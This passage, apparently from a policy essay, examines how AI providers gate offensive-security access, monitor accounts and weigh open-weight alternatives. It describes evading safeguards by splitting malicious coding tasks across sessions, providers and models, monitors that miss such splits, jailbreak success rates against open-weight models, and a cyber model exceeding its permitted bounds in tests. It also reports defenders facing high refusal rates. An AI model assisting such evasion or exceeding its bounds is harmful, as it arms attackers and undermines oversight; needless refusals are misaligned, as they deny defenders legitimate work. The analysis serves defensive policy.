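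Verified users also give up privacy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government identity check and know-your-customer checks like those banks use. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, so people doing unusually sensitive security work must leave a record of it with the provider. Some organisations are exempt. OpenAI treats retention as a separate setting, so joining Daybreak does not change it.

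Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access gives AI companies a new kind of power over security firms, whose ability to compete now depends partly on which models they can use. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them behind attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

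OpenAI has tried to reduce the financial barrier with *Daybreak*, which offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and maintainers of open-source software. A subsidy helps a small team that can prove its identity, but not a researcher who has no employer or wants to stay anonymous.

### When someone steals or misuses a verified account

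Verified accounts are more attractive to steal because they can do more, so both companies have added security requirements. OpenAI announced that individual members would need hardware keys from September 2026, and its later guide gives existing users until 1 October. A hardware key is a physical device required to sign in, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone.

Stolen API keys are a separate risk. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random point in a seven-day life will work for another three and a half days on average. Under this rule, the activist who ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month would have had to keep stealing new ones. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access bans long-lived keys and requires phishing-resistant sign-in. OpenAI by default accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from networks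 it has approved, so a stolen key should not work from another network.

Strict rules can lock out the rightful owner too. A Daybreak user who loses every hardware key can start account recovery with a saved recovery key but must then wait 48 hours. OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass this process, so a thief cannot persuade them to do so. A user who has also lost the recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

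None of this stops a verified person from misusing their access. Identity checks show that someone works in security, but not that the target has permitted a particular job. Anthropic requires background checks for Red Team Access and limits the number of users, which reduces the risk from insiders. But on its Team plan, Defense Access applies to everyone in the organisation, whether or not they do security work.

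Contracts are another deterrent. Under the terms of OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, a customer's answers and attestations on the application form become part of its agreement with the company. A false statement on the form has clearer legal consequences than one typed into a chat, although this will not deter someone who applied under a stolen identity.

A provider should therefore keep monitoring verified accounts and interpret the results using what it knows about them. Exploit code requested by an approved testing team may need no action if it concerns a system the team is testing. The same code aimed at an unrelated hospital deserves immediate review. The reviewer should also check whether the customer or the AI agent chose the target. International Business Times reports that, in tests without deployment safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber went outside its permitted bounds in 5.51%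 of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%.

### Notice, human review and appeal

An approved user may be blocked without having done anything suspicious. At Anthropic, for example, approval applies to one organisation and does not carry over to a person's other accounts, and on some plans an administrator must also turn on the access. A useful notice would distinguish a configuration problem from work outside the approved scope and from suspected misuse, since the user has to respond differently to each. It can leave out the signal that raised the suspicion, since naming it would also help an attacker.

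Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety flags for accounts in its verification programme. This is sensible because a second automated check may repeat the first one's mistakes. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude, does not yet support such reviews, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations with a data retention exemption.

Anthropic and OpenAI both let users dispute a block. In its September email, Anthropic offered a form for reporting suspected false positives and said staff would review the specific block. OpenAI asks users to contact support with the error, the time and a redacted description of the task, and to say whether they have permission to test the systems involved. Users need to know a block occurred before they can dispute it, which is another reason to tell them about a change of model.

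Applicants have less recourse against a failed verification. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it would sometimes decline eligible applicants by mistake, and offered an appeal form. Its December guidance lets declined applicants reapply after seven days and recommends doing so if they have stronger evidence. OpenAI may offer another attempt, but its support staff cannot overturn the result or explain the checks behind it, so applicants may not know what to change.

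After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and apologised. Those users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. It would be fairer to put them at the front of the queue and, where the risk allowed, let them keep access during the review.

How long an appeal takes matters as much as its outcome. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. Someone responding to a live intrusion cannot wait even two days, so security teams need to apply beforehand. When a user appeals a suspension, the provider should also assign the decision to a person other than the original reviewer, who can see the evidence and the user's explanation.

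### A tester builds a remote-administration tool

Suppose a firm with two penetration testers is hired to test a client's network. One of them uses a coding agent to build a remote-administration tool that contacts the firm's server, carries out instructions from it and starts whenever the computer does. The client wants to know whether its staff would notice an intruder, so the tester asks for a version that shows nothing on screen. An account-level monitor flags the combination. The tester says the client has authorised the work, but an attacker could say the same.

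The service can **answer safely** by helping with a version that displays a notice and records every connection. The tester can keep developing the rest of the program while a reviewer looks at the case. If the tester insists on the hidden version, the service can **refuse** to write that function and say so, which delays the project somewhat but doesn't stop it. Refusing every further request would be excessive at this stage, since companies also use remote support tools that run silently.

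**Limiting tools** fits the development stage well. If the agent can run the program only in an isolated environment, the tester can still debug it, but the agent can't use it against a stranger's computer. The tester could still copy the code elsewhere, so the restriction doesn't settle whether the service should supply the hidden version. **Moving the tester to a less capable model** would slow the tester down but barely hinder an attacker, because an older model could write most of these functions.

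Verification is the most useful step. The provider can ask for evidence of the contract, the systems it covers and the dates of the test, with confidential details removed. Under Anthropic's rules, building offensive tools requires Red Team Access, which this firm might get if both testers hold the right certifications and the firm meets the other conditions. Because the work is for a client, the firm also needs approval for external use, which takes about another week. If the two reviews happen one after the other, the firm should allow at least three weeks. A tester working as an individual could get only Defense Access, so the service might keep refusing this work even if the contract was genuine.

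The combination of functions does not justify suspension, because an authorised test might require it. Suspicion would be much stronger if the program contacted computers outside the client's network, or if its server had appeared in earlier attacks. The service should not share indicators with other firms until a reviewer has confirmed such evidence. If those firms blocked the tester's server by mistake, they would spoil the test and might damage the testing firm's business for months.

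If the client confirms the contract, the provider should lift the restrictions for that work and record the reason, so that it does not have to ask the same questions again. If the client denies it, the provider should first check that it has asked someone who would know, because companies often keep a test secret from most of their staff. If a senior person with authority over the network also denies it, the provider has good reason to suspend the account. Signs that the program is already running on the client's computers would justify warning the client, sharing the indicators and reporting the case to the authorities.

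## When the pieces come from other providers or open models

Most responses to a flag withhold something the user still needs from that provider, but the user may be able to get it from a competing service, public code, or an open-weight model on a private computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that one operator in the Talos logs gave up on a restricted model partway through a job and finished with an uncensored one.

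The definition by Sun and colleagues extends easily to this case. Let *C₁* be the set of functions that an attacker gets from one provider, *C₂* the set from another, and *O* everything that comes from public code, open-weight models or the attacker's own work. The attacker has all the functions for task *h* when

*I(h)* ⊆ *C₁* ∪ *C₂* ∪ *O*

Each provider can observe only the pieces requested from it. Suppose a task needs five functions, and the attacker gets two from each of two providers and copies the fifth from public code. A monitor that flags accounts for requesting four of the five would miss this attacker at both providers, even if each provider perfectly linked the attacker's accounts on its own service.

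Refusing to write a function also does little to stop an attacker who can get it elsewhere, so a provider gains most by watching for functions that few others can supply.

### Combining models that are each safe alone

Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can gain a lot by using two models with different weaknesses. Their strong models were three versions of Claude 3, which refused nearly all the malicious coding requests. Their weaker models were open-weight models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, which usually complied but often produced code that did not work.

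The researchers divided tasks in two ways. For tasks with an obvious division, a person decided in advance which part each model would do. For the others, the weaker model generated the requests to the stronger one. In both cases, the stronger model did difficult work that looked harmless, and the weaker model did the malicious part.

One test used 300 requests for programs that did a legitimate job but contained a deliberate security flaw, and the researchers split each request into parts by hand. The other used 130 requests for malicious scripts, which the weaker model split. The table shows the success rates when the stronger model was Claude 3 Opus.

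| Task | Weaker model | Weaker model alone | Claude 3 Opus alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate flaw | Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Code with a deliberate flaw | Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Code with a deliberate flaw | Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Malicious scripts | Mistral 7B | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Malicious scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

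The gain in the first row came from combining the models, not just from dividing the task. When Llama 2 70B did both parts itself, it succeeded only 3.3% of the time. But the gain varied greatly between models, and Mixtral's six-point improvement on flawed code could be due to chance.

These percentages are also uncertain because GPT-4 judged whether the code worked, which some of the researchers found hard to do without AI help. Each task needed only a single script, so the study provides little evidence about integrating the parts of a large program. The models it used are long out of date, and an open-weight model could probably now give an attacker most of what Claude 3 Opus contributed.

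The conclusion about testing has held up better than the numbers. Claude 3 Opus produced no flawed code by itself, so a developer who tested it alone would have judged it safe for this purpose. Such a result can also become outdated without any change to the model, because another company may release a model that complements it. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing combinations of models while a model is in use.

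An assessor following this advice should pair the monitored model with the best open-weight model available, and also measure what the open-weight model achieves alone. Without the second measurement, the assessor might blame the monitored service for attacks that didn't need it. In the 2025 study by Brown and colleagues, for example, the strongest open-weight model did as well alone as with help from GPT-5.

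### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and closed models on 70 tasks that each tested a particular security skill. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

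The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the most capable models by an average of four months since January. This estimate covers general ability, which Epoch AI measures with an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap on that index was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that it is six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports a NIST estimate of about four months. Lyptus Research made a separate estimate, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, by comparing models on how long their tasks would take a human expert.

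| Source of the estimate | What it measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate security skills | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
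| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Length of security task | 5.7 |

The estimates agree fairly well, given how differently the researchers made them. But a lag in months does not measure how much less capable open-weight models are. On a given test, a five-month lag means a gap of 5 percentage points if closed models improve by one point a month, and 25 points if they improve by five.

Some models are much less capable of carrying out attacks than others. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. In a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32% on this benchmark. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not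 identical set.

By contrast, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. If the 14% is for Claude Mythos Preview, the April model that Anthropic compares GLM-5.3 with, the findings don't conflict, because an open-weight model can nearly match the best closed model from the spring and still be well behind the newest.

Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, but did not work on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this comparison, but Irregular also found weak safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model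 GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). It had refused nearly 90% of the undivided tasks in DecompBench, so a model's refusal rate on one set of harmful tasks may be a poor guide to its refusal rate on another.

### Whether monitoring still matters

The argument that monitoring is futile is that an attacker who is blocked can simply switch. A short calculation shows when this is right. Let *s* be the share of attackers who would succeed with the monitored model, *o* the share who would succeed with the best substitute, and *R* the monitor's recall. If every attacker whom the monitor blocks switches at no cost, the overall success rate is

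(1 − *R*)*s* + *Ro* = *s* − *R*(*s* − *o*)

Monitoring therefore reduces attackers' success rate by the monitor's recall multiplied by the monitored model's uplift over the substitute. Suppose 80% of attackers would succeed with the monitored model and 50% with an open-weight substitute. A monitor with 60% recall reduces overall success from 80% to 62%. If the open-weight model were just as good, even perfect recall would not reduce success.

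For common malware components such as file encryption, an open model or another provider's model is probably about as good as the monitored one. The monitored model should help more when an attacker has to debug a large program or exploit a newly discovered flaw. This is one reason it matters which parts of an attack the monitored model helps with.

The best argument for monitoring the strongest models is that each new one may give attackers an advantage that open-weight models will take roughly four to seven months to match. A provider should monitor a new model most closely during those months. Later, it can relax the restrictions that interrupt legitimate users, because blocking work that open-weight models can also do prevents less harm.

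AISI calls the lag "a preparation time" for defenders. Anthropic used it this way by first offering Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But these discoveries don't protect users until they install the fixes. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. A software maker that takes months to distribute fixes could waste most of the lag.

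Developers of open-weight models could lengthen the lag by delaying release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months, and stronger controls would do little against someone who can remove them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk reportedly excludes open models.

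Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 after a break-in at the company. Its chief executive, Delangue, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can. Both may be right, since a well-staffed technology company can use a new defensive model much sooner than a hospital.

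Another argument for monitoring is that it makes attacks harder by pushing attackers to switch models. The difficulty is more likely to come from failed attempts, lost time and the work of moving a project than from the price of the new model, since switching may save money. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which also got less far.

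Monitoring also produces intelligence, which is useful even if the attacker later succeeds elsewhere. Because the operators of the GTG-1002 campaign used Claude, Anthropic was able to notify the organisations they had targeted. If they had run a model on their own machines, no AI provider would have had records to examine. More attackers may do this, as Saxe expects, and stricter blocking could encourage it. A provider should therefore preserve and analyse the evidence before a suspended user disappears.

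The argument that detection is futile is convincing for common components but not for the hardest work. It gives no reason to stop collecting evidence about attackers who still use closed services, but a provider should not count every blocked account as a prevented attack.

### Sharing evidence between providers

Evidence from one provider can give another reason to suspect requests that look ordinary. Suppose a reviewer at the first company confirms that an account is building malware and shares the address of the server the program contacts. The second company finds the same address in a customer's code and reviews that account. It can then act, even though the two functions it wrote for that customer would never have triggered its own monitor.

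This works only after somebody has noticed the attack. In the earlier example, where each provider supplied two functions, neither company would have anything to share. The companies could instead pool lists of the functions each customer has obtained, using a common identifier for each customer. The combined list would show four of the five functions.

But pooling would expose every customer's work to competing companies, and would wrongly flag more programmers who use several services. It would also require the companies to recognise the same person across their systems, which an attacker could prevent by using separate identities. Sharing confirmed cases is a better compromise because it exposes far fewer people.

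Confirming flags before sharing them is important because each mistake is repeated at every company that receives it. In the earlier example of a million accounts, 172 flags remained after two automated checks, and about 100 of them were false. Sending all 172 to four other companies would produce about 400 mistaken warnings about innocent users. After human review, only two innocent users were still flagged, so sharing the remaining flags would produce eight mistaken warnings.

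AI companies already share some information. OpenAI gave industry partners technical details from the case of the Russian-speaking operator. In December 2025, it also planned to refine shared threat models through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. A threat model, which describes how a kind of attack might happen, could help a company decide which combinations of functions to look for, but it would not identify a particular operator.

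Companies that host open-weight models for customers could join these exchanges, since they can monitor the requests they process. Nobody can monitor requests to a model that an attacker runs privately.

### Detecting the finished program

Wherever its components came from, the malware eventually has to run on a victim's computer. Security software there can compare the program's file with known malware, but this works poorly against a newly written program, which may not match any. Software that monitors what programs do can still detect, for example, that an unfamiliar one is encrypting thousands of documents.

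Security software on the computer can also use information that no AI provider has, such as which remote administration tools an organisation has approved. If the organisation allows only those, the software can flag the attacker's tool even when the requests that produced it were identical to a legitimate developer's. It still raises false alarms, because a new backup program may encrypt thousands of documents, as ransomware does.

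It is uncertain how well this software detects AI-written malware. None of the studies described so far measured it, and the documented cases provide only indirect evidence. Check Point found VoidLink by examining malware samples, which shows that researchers could recognise it but not that security software would have stopped it. The Russian-speaking espionage group evidently regarded security products as a serious obstacle, since it had AI agents rebuild its malware after detection. The rebuilding also suggests that one successful detection may not protect victims for long.

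Tests of how well models can carry out attacks do not fill this gap. AISI notes that its simulated networks lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that its tests do not penalise a model for setting off alerts.

A direct test would run AI-written malware, human-written malware and legitimate programs with the same functions on isolated machines protected by several security products. Researchers would compare recall for the two kinds of malware and report the false-positive rate for the legitimate programs separately. They would also need to measure the damage done before a product intervened, because stopping ransomware after it has encrypted 500 of 100,000 files counts the same towards recall as stopping it after 90,000.

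AI-written malware should be less of a problem for security software that monitors what programs do than for software that compares files with known malware. Ransomware has to encrypt the victim's files whoever wrote it, but faster coding lets an attacker produce more programs that match no known file. This prediction is based on how the two methods work, and only testing would show whether a particular product does worse on AI-written programs. Organisations can rely less on detection by keeping backups that programs on their network cannot change, so they can restore their files even if the security software misses the malware.
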